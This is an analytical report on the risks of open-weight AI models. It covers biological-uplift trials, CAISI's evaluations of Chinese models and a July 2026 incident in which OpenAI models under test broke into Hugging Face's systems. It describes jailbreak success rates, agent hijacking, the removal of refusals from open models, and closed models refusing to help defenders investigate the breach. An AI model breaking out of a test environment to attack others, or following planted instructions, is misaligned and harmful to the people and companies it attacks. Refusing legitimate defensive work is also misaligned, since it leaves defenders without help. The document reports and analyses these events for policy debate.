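These results come from 2023 models that are far out of date, and they are weaker evidence about open weights than people on either side assumed. One of RAND's two models refused so many questions that its users went back to Google, so the experiment partly measured safeguards that anyone can remove from an open model. Users could get answers from the other model more easily, but they did slightly worse than the internet-only teams. OpenAI gave the biologists in its study a special version of GPT-4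 that did not refuse, which is closer to an open model with its safeguards removed, and they improved the most.

### How an inconclusive result became a safe one

People read the OpenAI study in opposite ways. The newsletter article *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* reported that the model posed "negligible additional risk". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that the study should leave readers more worried than comforted.

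A result is statistically significant if luck alone would rarely produce a difference that large. A non-significant result may mean only that too few people took part to detect a real effect. The 95% interval calculated from RAND's published scores runs from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. The internet-only plans averaged 3.5, between the bands RAND labelled "untenable" and "problematic". The experiment could not rule out an improvement of 0.8, which would have moved the average into the "problematic" band.

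OpenAI's result also depended on how strictly the company corrected for chance. The study tested two groups of people on five tasks, with five measures for each, which makes 50 comparisons. At the usual threshold of 5%, two or three would look significant even if the model had no effect. OpenAI therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. Counting all 50 would lower it to 0.1%. According to a footnote, the difference would have been significant if the researchers had tested only total accuracy, with no correction.

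The correction is standard and reasonable, because it prevents researchers from running dozens of tests and reporting only the one that worked. But it reduces false alarms by making real effects easier to miss, and OpenAI itself warned that missing a danger may be much worse than a false alarm when the purpose is to detect risk early. If a trial of 50 people found more heart attacks among those who took a new drug, but too few to be significant, it would not prove the drug safe or dangerous. The 0.88-point gain likewise does not prove safety or danger.

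Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that neither study was conclusive, which is the more defensible position. OpenAI later reported that its o1-preview model was significantly more useful than Google to trained experts planning an attack, but could not meaningfully help novices. The blog Planned Obsolescence objected that OpenAI's tests did not clearly establish the claim about novices.

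### Trials with novices, 2025 and 2026

By late 2024, researchers could still draw opposite conclusions from the evidence. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that research to date did not support popular concerns, and recommended studying every stage from an idea to a usable weapon. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, used examples to argue that models could already guide a motivated user. These claims are partly compatible, because a model can guide someone correctly without doing so better than other sources.

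Later trials comparing people with and without access to models show that models now help considerably with written work. Anthropic gave people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with only basic internet resources and others with its models as well. In results reported in May 2025, people using Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as the internet-only group. The groups were small and Anthropic was testing its own model, though it had little commercial reason to exaggerate the danger of a product it was about to sell.

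A larger experiment, published in early 2026, gave novices eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. One group could use several leading models, and the other had only the internet. The group with models was about four times as accurate (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices did not elicit everything the models could do, and more practised users might gain more.

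In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with either leading models or only the internet. Together, the tasks resembled making a virus. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The people with models did better on four of the five separate tasks. Across all the tasks, the estimated success rate was 1.4 times as high with a model, but the plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 includes no difference.

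The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists. It cannot rule out that models doubled a low completion rate, which could matter if many people tried. If models raised the rate from 5% to 10%, a trial would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot with a similar design at Los Alamos National Laboratory, in which employees without laboratory experience attempted a routine experiment on bacteria. It notes that such studies can take months to plan and run. By the time results are available, newer models have therefore usually overtaken the ones tested.

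All the leading models named in these larger trials were closed, but the results still matter for open weights. An estimate in Astral Codex Ten puts the best open models only about six months behind the best closed ones. A trial of a leading closed model therefore roughly indicates what anyone will be able to download six months later and run without safeguards or monitoring by the developer.

### Testing the worst version of an open model

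OpenAI tried to measure the danger of an open model directly before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025. Acting as a skilled attacker might, its researchers trained the larger version, which has about 117 billion parameters, to stop refusing requests, then trained it further on biology problems with web browsing and on computer-hacking challenges. This addresses a weakness in ordinary safety tests, which examine a model as released and not as an attacker could change it.

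The altered model scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be under its threshold for high biological or hacking risk. It was at most slightly more capable in biology than open models from Chinese developers. OpenAI took these results as support for publishing.

Using two baselines made the tests better than those in most earlier work. But similar scores do not mean similar risk, because OpenAI could monitor and block people who used o3, which it cannot do with gpt-oss. The company also set the threshold, ran the tests and wanted to release the model, so outsiders have a good reason to repeat the work. The tests scored answers to problems, so measuring laboratory skill requires trials like Active Site's.

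Developers may also be able to publish models that never learned the most dangerous material. In another project from August 2025, *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed documents about biological threats from the training data before training 6.9-billion-parameter models. The filtering used less than 1% of the total computation and did not noticeably harm the models' other abilities. When the researchers tried to put the knowledge back, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, over ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods.

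This is the strongest answer so far to the Llama exercise, in which $200 was enough to undo the safeguards. But filtered models could still use dangerous information given to them, for instance through a search tool or by an attacker who has found the right papers. The models were also small, and a more capable one might work out some of the information removed from its training data.

### How each side chooses its baseline

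Critics of open models overstate the added risk when they count every dangerous answer a model gives as added danger. The early experiments made this mistake by not comparing the models' answers with what people could already find on the internet. Readers of the novice trials can make the same mistake if they blame open weights for help that closed models already give, sometimes despite their safeguards.

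Defenders of open weights can measure added risk against the models already available today. Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, argues that two million open models are already on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and that many run on a laptop, so no single switch could turn them off. Krikorian is the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which signed the July 2026 letter in support of open weights. The argument is correct about models that people have already downloaded, but it doesn't show that publishing a more capable one adds no risk.

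Comparing each new open model only with those already available can hide a large cumulative increase in risk. Suppose 10% of novices can do some dangerous task using the internet, and each new open model raises the success rate by a tenth of its previous level. The rate is 11% after the first release and 26% after the tenth. Yet each developer can truthfully say that its own model added less than three percentage points, because the baseline includes every earlier release. This objection applies to OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with existing open models, but not to its comparison with o3.

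The moving baseline, meaning the best open model already available, is still right for some decisions. If an equally capable model is already on the internet, a developer who withholds its own prevents little harm and gives up whatever good the model would do. A government deciding whether to allow open releases in general would do better to compare against a world in which none had happened. Researchers could inform both kinds of decision by reporting two figures for every model, one against the moving baseline and one against a fixed starting point, such as the internet without AI.

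A comparison made on release day can also go out of date. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that later retraining can further weaken a model's safeguards, and that leading models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. It calls for explicit rules on what should trigger a new comparison, which would at least help people prepare.

An essay in Astral Codex Ten makes a case for waiting until a smaller disaster happens, based partly on bioterrorists' poor record. The median number of deaths in known incidents outside governments is zero, and the essay predicts that AI will double attackers' effectiveness before multiplying it a thousandfold, so a small attack should come first. The best objection, which the essay also raises, is that such attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one between those two points. Waiting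 is a better plan for harms that happen every day, such as computer crime, than for rare ones.

### The 2024 US report and what followed

In July 2024 the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration published the report on open-weight models that the White House order of October 2023 had requested. The report assessed marginal risk and found the evidence insufficient to show either that restrictions were necessary or that they never would be. It recommended that the government not restrict open weights at that time, but collect evidence, set thresholds for concern and be ready to act if a model crossed them.

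Supporters of open models often cite the first recommendation without the second. The report based its conclusion on the evidence available in 2024 and predicted that the conclusion would change. The later trials provide the kind of evidence the report called for, and they show a much larger effect on written tasks than the 2024 experiments did.

President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. His administration's AI plan that July encouraged open models and called for government testers to examine leading systems for national-security risks, including biological ones. It set no level of ability above which developers must keep their weights private, but it did call for federally funded institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. This defence works whether an attacker learned from an open model, a closed one or a library. By July 2026, Krikorian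 was describing a US government that increasingly saw AI as a security asset to control, and government testers had begun to evaluate Chinese open-weight models.

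## US government evaluations of Chinese open-weight models

The US government tests AI models at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created CAISI in June 2025 by renaming and redirecting the US AI Safety Institute. He had said in May that people wanted somewhere to ask whether a model was safe, but that "we're not going to regulate it," according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

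CAISI tests models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. It is also industry's main contact in the government, and its mission includes "U.S. dominance" of international standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. That title is the office's newest name, and Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that the federal government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". CAISI grades foreign models while promoting their American competitors, so it has an interest in the grades, as Tesla and Waymo do in their own crash figures, and its methods need checking.

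### Five reports in ten months

The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 told CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models. Its first five reports covered different things:

| Model and report date | What CAISI measured | Main American models compared | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | Ability, cost, security, censorship, adoption | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | DeepSeek lags in performance, cost, security and adoption |
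| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Ability, censorship, adoption | GPT-5, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Best Chinese model so far, still behind |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Ability, cost | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About 8 months behind, but cheap |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Ability, security, safeguards | GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | Probably the best open-weight model at its release |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 (with the UK) | Hacking ability only | Leading closed models | Well below the best, but above GLM-5.2 |

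NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* was the harshest of the reports. It found that the best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task, an attack called agent hijacking. With a common jailbreak, a prompt that gets around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

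Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1, though it outscored every American model on one mathematics test. CAISI also measured how often models' answers agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points. Kimi's answers agreed with about 26% of them when it was prompted in Chinese and 7% in English.

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. DeepSeek's own results had shown the model performing on par with American models that were only two months old.

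GLM-5.2 comes from Z.ai, another Beijing company. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged the model similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and similar in hacking ability to Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit without any stated malicious purpose. Defenders can use such help too, as they did with GLM-5.2 after the Hugging Face breach that July. The model answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, but none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it.

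The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) joined CAISI to test Moonshot's Kimi K3 within a week of its release. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with no active defenders. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best American models did so six and seven times.

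### How CAISI calculates "months behind"

CAISI uses item response theory, a method from school testing, with models as the students and tasks as the exam questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), which is 50% when ability equals difficulty. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded successes and failures, which lets it compare models that took somewhat different sets of tests.

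On the scale CAISI uses, each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

CAISI converts a gap in scores to a lag in months by finding an American model with a similar score and counting back to its release. It also fits a straight line through each country's record-setting models, and in the May report the American line was about eight months ahead of the Chinese one.

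The choice of benchmarks affects the result far more than statistical error does. The American frontier rose by about 200 points in the six months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, so the 28-point margin of error on DeepSeek's score is equivalent to slightly less than a month of progress. DeepSeek V4 Pro was within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5 on six of the nine tests, but 33 to 39 points behind on the other three, which tested abstract reasoning, hacking and translating programs into other languages. A suite of only the first six would show a near-tie, mostly because both models score close to 100% on several of them.

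CAISI's own suite has also changed. Abstract reasoning made up a fifth of the total weight in the May report, but none of the 15 benchmarks in the GLM-5.2 report tested it, so the fall from eight months in May to six in July is not evidence that the gap narrowed. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AISI, offers better evidence on that question. It compares models on a fixed set of 70 short hacking tasks and on longer simulated attacks, and puts recent open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The gap still depends on the type of test, since GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the short tasks and almost seven on the long attacks.

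The gap also depends on the comparison date. CAISI measures it at a model's release, when it is smallest. GLM-5.2 was about six months behind in June 2026. If no better Chinese model had appeared by October, GLM-5.2 would still have been the best, and the gap would have grown to about ten months.

Credible figures therefore support both a large and a small gap between US and Chinese models. In November 2026, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. A month earlier, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) had put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. These claims don't necessarily conflict. On one of CAISI's mathematics tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored three points below GPT-5.5 (96% against 99%) but made more than three times as many mistakes.

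None of these figures predicts when Chinese developers will match the newest American models. AISI warns that its estimate does not show whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. A lag in ability also doesn't measure marginal risk.

### Whether the private tests tilt the result

Some of CAISI's benchmarks are private, including PortBench, the program-translation test on which DeepSeek did badly. CAISI keeps them secret so that developers can't train on the questions. But outsiders also can't check whether the questions are fair, and as of May CAISI had not published a full description of PortBench.

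Published scores for one pair of models give no sign that PortBench, a private test, is biased against the Chinese model, or that DeepSeek's public score was inflated more than its American counterpart's. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini scored 74% and 73% on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known public test of software repair, and 44% and 41% on PortBench. If DeepSeek had trained on public test questions and American developers had not, its model should have done worse on PortBench than an American model with the same public score. PortBench seems mainly to separate strong models from weaker ones better than SWE-bench Verified does.

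Public tests also show a large gap. On ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon researchers developed, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and GPT-5.5 scored 41%. On a public set of hacking challenges that CAISI compiled, the scores were 39% and 71%. Anyone with access to the models can repeat these tests. However, CAISI tested versions of the American models that ordinary customers cannot get, with some safeguards switched off.

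CAISI's published methods address other suspicions about its evaluations. CAISI says it committed to its overall benchmark suite in advance instead of choosing tests by their results. It ran the Chinese models with the developers' recommended settings and reproduced some of the developers' own scores to rule out errors. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, it used a prompt from Z.ai, which an evaluator trying to make the model look bad would not have done, since scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. CAISI also advises evaluators to read transcripts for signs that a model cheated.

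NIST's statistical guidance, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), distinguishes a model's accuracy on one fixed benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The "months behind" figure is limited in this respect because it comes from a small set of benchmarks that CAISI chose, yet readers take it as a measure of general ability. The statistical model used to calculate it also gives each AI system a single ability score, although DeepSeek V4 Pro was level with the best in some kinds of mathematics and far behind in abstract reasoning.

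### Which American model sets the price

The September 2025 announcement said that DeepSeek's models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models", based on one American model that cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek V3.1 for similar performance. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* identifies the American model as GPT-5-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of OpenAI's main model. The full report explained the choice and acknowledged its limits, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. The comparison is useful to a buyer looking for the cheapest adequate model, but a single pair of models is not enough to support a general claim about DeepSeek's prices.

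In May 2026, CAISI was more explicit about how it chose American models for its cost comparison. It excluded those that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks than DeepSeek V4 Pro or cost significantly more per word fragment processed, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. This rule favours the American side because it removes every expensive American model before the comparison starts. DeepSeek's model was still cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, by as much as 53%, and CAISI listed this among its key findings.

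The UK institute instead chose closed models with similar hacking ability and found a much wider cost difference. On tasks that both models solved reliably, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, or about 98% less. The two institutes' figures can both be right because GPT-5.4 mini is far cheaper than Opus 4.5.

### Security, censorship and "adversary AI"

Lutnick introduced the DeepSeek report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The only foreign models in the report were DeepSeek's, so it could not support a conclusion about foreign AI in general. *The DeepSeek Report* (2025), a blog post by the firm Winsome Marketing, objected that this rhetoric made the government report impossible to read as a purely technical assessment, but added that the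 findings could still be right. This is fair, since Lutnick's rhetoric does not affect the accuracy of the hijacking result.

The report's structure encouraged the same mixture by putting hijacking, censorship and download counts in a single list of findings, although they are separate issues. A hijacked agent can leak a company's passwords. A model that repeats party narratives misinforms its users, which is a serious problem in a history lesson but matters very little when repairing code. Download counts measure only a model's popularity.

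The censorship test also covers only one government's narratives. On one set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1 echoed misleading Chinese Communist Party claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. This is good evidence about Chinese propaganda, but it can't show that the American models are neutral on other subjects. MeriTalk (2025) noted that CAISI had not included Grok, an American model known to have produced misinformation and hateful language.

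Supporters of restrictions sometimes claim more than CAISI's reports show. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security essay by a former State Department official, says CAISI has found party alignment deepening with every new Chinese model, in Chinese, English and other languages. But in December 2025 CAISI named R1-0528 as the most censored Chinese model it had tested, although it had also tested the newer V3.1. It called Kimi K2 Thinking relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Its next three reports contained no censorship results.

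### Political pressure on CAISI

On August 13, 2026, Representative Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), complained about that silence in a letter to Lutnick (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He asked why CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship, which it was supposed to study under the administration's own plan. He also cited reports that CAISI had been blocked from publishing model assessments, but did not say who had blocked it.

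Khanna also objected to the turnover of directors. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the job in April after four days, and Chris Fall left in July after three months. The letter is unreliable on Fall's departure, since it first says that he resigned and later that the White House ousted him, but the reports themselves confirm that the censorship results are missing. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the agency's senior officials to the White House.

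Pressure on CAISI can make its verdicts on Chinese models milder as well as harsher. Critics of Lutnick's language worry that CAISI exaggerates the danger, whereas Khanna worries that it is leaving some of the danger out. Both concerns point to a gap in its safeguards against bias. Committing to benchmarks in advance stops testers from dropping an unwelcome score, but it doesn't stop officials from withholding a whole report or leaving out a subject. According to the Just Security essay, CAISI tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but the results went unpublished for months because the department's leaders could not decide what to do. A published timetable, with a fixed list of subjects for every model, would show when a report was late or a subject was missing. CAISI continued to publish after Khanna's letter, releasing an assessment of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3,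 on September 17.

### Open, Chinese and weakly safeguarded

All the Chinese models in these reports are open-weight, and nearly all the American ones are closed, so a reader can easily attribute a difference to a model's country of origin when it comes from openness, or the reverse. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quoted a supporter who took the DeepSeek results to confirm that Chinese models in general "are easier to subvert".

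OpenAI's gpt-oss is both American and open-weight, so its scores help separate differences between countries from differences between open and closed models. In CAISI's December 2025 scores, DeepSeek V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of eight ability tests, losing only the two hacking tests, and Kimi K2 Thinking beat it on seven. American dominance in these results therefore came from closed models. However, gpt-oss is much smaller than both Chinese models, so the scores aren't a fair comparison of the two countries' open models.

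There is less evidence on safeguards. NIST's announcement of the DeepSeek results gives averages for the American models in the hijacking and jailbreak tests, but no separate figure for gpt-oss. The American models that CAISI names in its safeguard tests of GLM-5.2 are all closed. The comparison was realistic but unequal, because CAISI tested the American models with the extra filters their owners apply for the public and GLM-5.2 without such filters, as someone would run it on a private computer.

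Known failures come from several combinations of openness and nationality:

| Model | Access | Developer | Evidence on safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Open-weight | American | Outside developers removed its refusals for about $200 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Open-weight | Chinese | Answered 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | Chinese | Refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but no exploit-building tasks |
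| ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok | Closed | American | Federal investigators still obtained detailed plans for attacks |

Dille's *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (2026) reports the last result, which comes from the Government Accountability Office, the auditor of federal programmes. The result shows that a closed American model can also have weak safeguards, though its owner can fix them for everyone at once. The difference between DeepSeek R1-0528 and GLM-5.2 shows that Chinese developers can improve their models' resistance to attack. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls.

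That effort did not satisfy Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time and never worked on Anthropic's protected models. This comparison is also between an open Chinese model and closed American ones. CAISI also points out that people who run GLM-5.2 themselves can get around its safeguards. That weakness comes from openness and would be just as serious in an open American model.

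CAISI could separate the causes without much difficulty by running its hijacking and safeguard tests on recent American open-weight models of similar size. It could also test one Chinese model both on its own computers and through the developer's service, so that only the mode of access changed and not the model's nationality. CAISI did not use Z.ai's or DeepSeek's services and noted that results there might differ, especially for security. The Just Security essay favours restricting Chinese models, but it proposes a single standard for open and closed models, American or foreign. People who expect Chinese models to fail such a standard because they are Chinese should support applying it, since it would test that expectation.

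### Whether working with the UK reduced the dispute

The same essay argues that joint assessments with allies would be harder for Beijing to dismiss as American protectionism. This is plausible, but there is no good evidence that the Kimi K3 assessment drew less dispute than CAISI's solo reports. Khanna and the essay both rely on the Kimi K3 assessment, but both already supported closer scrutiny of Chinese models. Acceptance by Moonshot, Chinese officials or American defenders of open weights would be much stronger evidence, but there is little record of how any of them responded.

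Even if the Kimi K3 assessment had a quieter reception, it would be hard to attribute that to British involvement, because the assessment covered only hacking, not cost or censorship, and carried no statement about American dominance. The institutes also stated plainly that they could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and that they based the model's overall hacking score on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

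The separate work of the two institutes is more persuasive than their joint report. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability matched that of Opus 4.6, and AISI found the same with its own set of short tasks. AISI presents its results as a comparison of open and closed models and hardly mentions nationality. The two bodies share methods, so their agreement is not fully independent. But a reader who suspects the Commerce Department of favouring American companies can check its estimate against one from a government with less at stake.

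## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 and the lessons each side drew

In July 2026, during an internal test of their hacking ability, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. Closed models refused much of the work of investigating the breach, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model that CAISI assessed the same month. People on both sides of the dispute over open weights soon cited the breach to support views they already held.

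### What people concluded before they knew the attacker

Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, but the public did not know whose model was responsible until OpenAI came forward on July 21. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) left open whether the attacker had used a closed model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model with none. The company drew the practical lesson that defenders should have a capable model ready to run on their own computers before an attack, but added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

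The conclusions had already broadened by July 20, when Fortune published *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026). Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that attackers' AI agents aren't bound by any guardrails, that defenders need the same capabilities, and that open source is the fastest way to give them to everyone. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, said that limiting American models on tasks that Chinese models will do just makes the United States less competitive.

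After OpenAI came forward, Delangue also said that the incident "proves a point we've long believed", that no single company working in secret will solve AI safety. OpenAI (2026) published his statement with its own account. Hugging Face held this view before the breach. Its April article, *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), argued that open models narrow the gap between attackers and defenders.

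Someone could hold the same view before and after learning that the attacker was OpenAI without distorting the evidence. The closed models refused to help the defenders regardless of who was attacking, so a lesson drawn from those refusals should still hold. But if the attacker had turned out to be an open-weight model, Delangue could still have said that defenders need equal tools, and his opponents would have cited the breach as support for their own position. OpenAI's announcement was new evidence mainly on the narrower question of how well closed developers control their own models.

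### The argument that openness helped

Andrew Ng made the fullest case for openness in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*. He wrote that some leading companies had described open models as dangerous because attackers can use them, and their own guarded models as the defence. In the Hugging Face breach, a closed model carried out the attack, other closed models failed to help the defenders because of their guardrails, and an open model did help. Ng accepted that models should refuse some requests, such as detailed directions for hurting someone. He concluded that open models increase safety by making defence easier.

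In an August 2 interview (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2026), Delangue said more generally that danger comes from powerful attackers facing weakly equipped defenders, and that wide access to AI makes the two sides more equal. He also said the breach showed that keeping models unreleased "doesn't really work", since unreleased models had caused it.

### The argument that openness would make it worse

Sceptics of open weights saw the breach as a preview of what open models would soon make possible. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, pointed out that OpenAI had turned off safeguards to measure its models' full ability. Open models are only months behind, so anyone will soon be able to download one with similar abilities and remove its safeguards, and its developer will be unable to recall it.

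Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* notes that the owner of a closed model can block an attacker's account and also report the attacker to the police. The newsletter's main writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, but the point is correct regardless. The same newsletter acknowledges that defenders have a clear need for open models.

Uren's premise about safeguards is well supported. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions of open models with their safeguards stripped out. His conclusion about the resulting harm is less certain. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, argued in PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026) that an attack like this one costs millions of dollars in computing. In her view, only AI companies and governments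 can afford that, and governments could already use human staff to hack companies. This is a good reason not to expect a wave of identical attacks immediately, but it is less reassuring over several years, because computing tends to get cheaper and a criminal may need only a much smaller attack.

Uren nevertheless opposes a general American ban on foreign open-weight models, because they fill a gap that American companies have left.

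### What depended on openness

The attack had little to do with whether the model was closed. Developers test models before release whether they plan to sell access or publish the weights, so a company preparing an open model could have lost control of it in the same way. Khlaaf blames poor isolation and a lack of monitoring. Delangue himself told CBS that the engineers had made mistakes and that Anthropic had faced similar problems. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI said that it had not applied its normal safeguards in the test, and that they would have sharply reduced or caught the behaviour. It also said that it expects open models to reach comparable ability soon.

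The breach weakens one common argument for closed models, that their owners can watch what they do. OpenAI did not connect its models to the attack until after Hugging Face had announced it, and the ability to monitor a model helps only if the company uses it. But OpenAI could shut the main model down once it knew, and it has since deactivated the model and restricted access even for its own researchers, which would have been impossible with published weights.

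The refusals depended on safeguards and access rules. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models that refused as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. They could not tell an investigator submitting evidence of an attack from an attacker. Platformer attributes the strictness of such limits partly to the Trump administration, which had demanded them as a condition of release. A closed model can have looser rules for approved defenders, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to such a programme after the breach. But a company without prior approval may have to wait for it during an emergency.

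Hugging Face's other reason for using GLM-5.2 was that it could run the model on its own computers, which kept stolen credentials and the attacker's data from leaving the company. This reason does depend on open weights, because a defender who cannot send such material to an outside firm needs a model that runs locally, and for most organisations that means an open-weight one.

Several accounts exaggerated what GLM-5.2 did. TechRadar's *In a twist of irony* said in its headline that the model had "contained" OpenAI's, and Fortune's first report said Hugging Face had used it to detect the attack. Hugging Face's disclosure says only that it used GLM-5.2 to analyse the record of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of days. It credits the detection to a separate system that used an unnamed language model. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*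 objects that the open model "just looked over a transcript after the fact". That correction is fair, but the essay understates the model's usefulness when it says that the attackers got everything they wanted and left. Hugging Face also had to remove them from its systems, and quick analysis helps a company identify which credentials it must replace.

| Part of the story | What it depended on |
|---|---|
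| OpenAI's models attacked another company | Safeguards switched off, and weak isolation and monitoring during a test |
| OpenAI could shut the main model down afterwards | Closed weights |
| Anthropic's models refused to analyse the evidence | Safeguards that could not recognise a defender, and no prior arrangement for access |
| GLM-5.2 analysed the evidence | Looser safeguards |
| The evidence stayed inside Hugging Face | Open weights |

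Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, pointed out that a ban on Chinese models would have denied an American company the tool it chose. But Hugging Face's disclosure mentions no attempt to use an American open-weight model, so it doesn't show that only a Chinese one would have worked. Delangue later told CBS that the company had used NVIDIA's modified version of the Chinese model.

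Helen Toner, who runs CSET and once sat on OpenAI's board, drew a lesson that fits neither camp. In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026), she argues that policy focuses on release and overlooks what companies do with their most advanced models before then. She proposes testing the best internal models regularly, perhaps every quarter. The facts support her conclusion better than Delangue's claim that withholding models doesn't work. The breach shows that release controls are not enough, but it can't show that they are useless, because they were never meant to prevent an accident inside a company.

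### The letter of July 24 and Anthropic's reply

On July 24, three days after OpenAI came forward, a group of companies published an open letter urging the government not to restrict open-weight models. The immediate cause was a reported plan to ban Chinese open-weight models. The letter as first published, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories, including Hugging Face, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and NVIDIA. OpenAI and Google joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. By August 2 the letter had 235 signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Microsoft's August version of the letter also lists Amazon and SpaceX.

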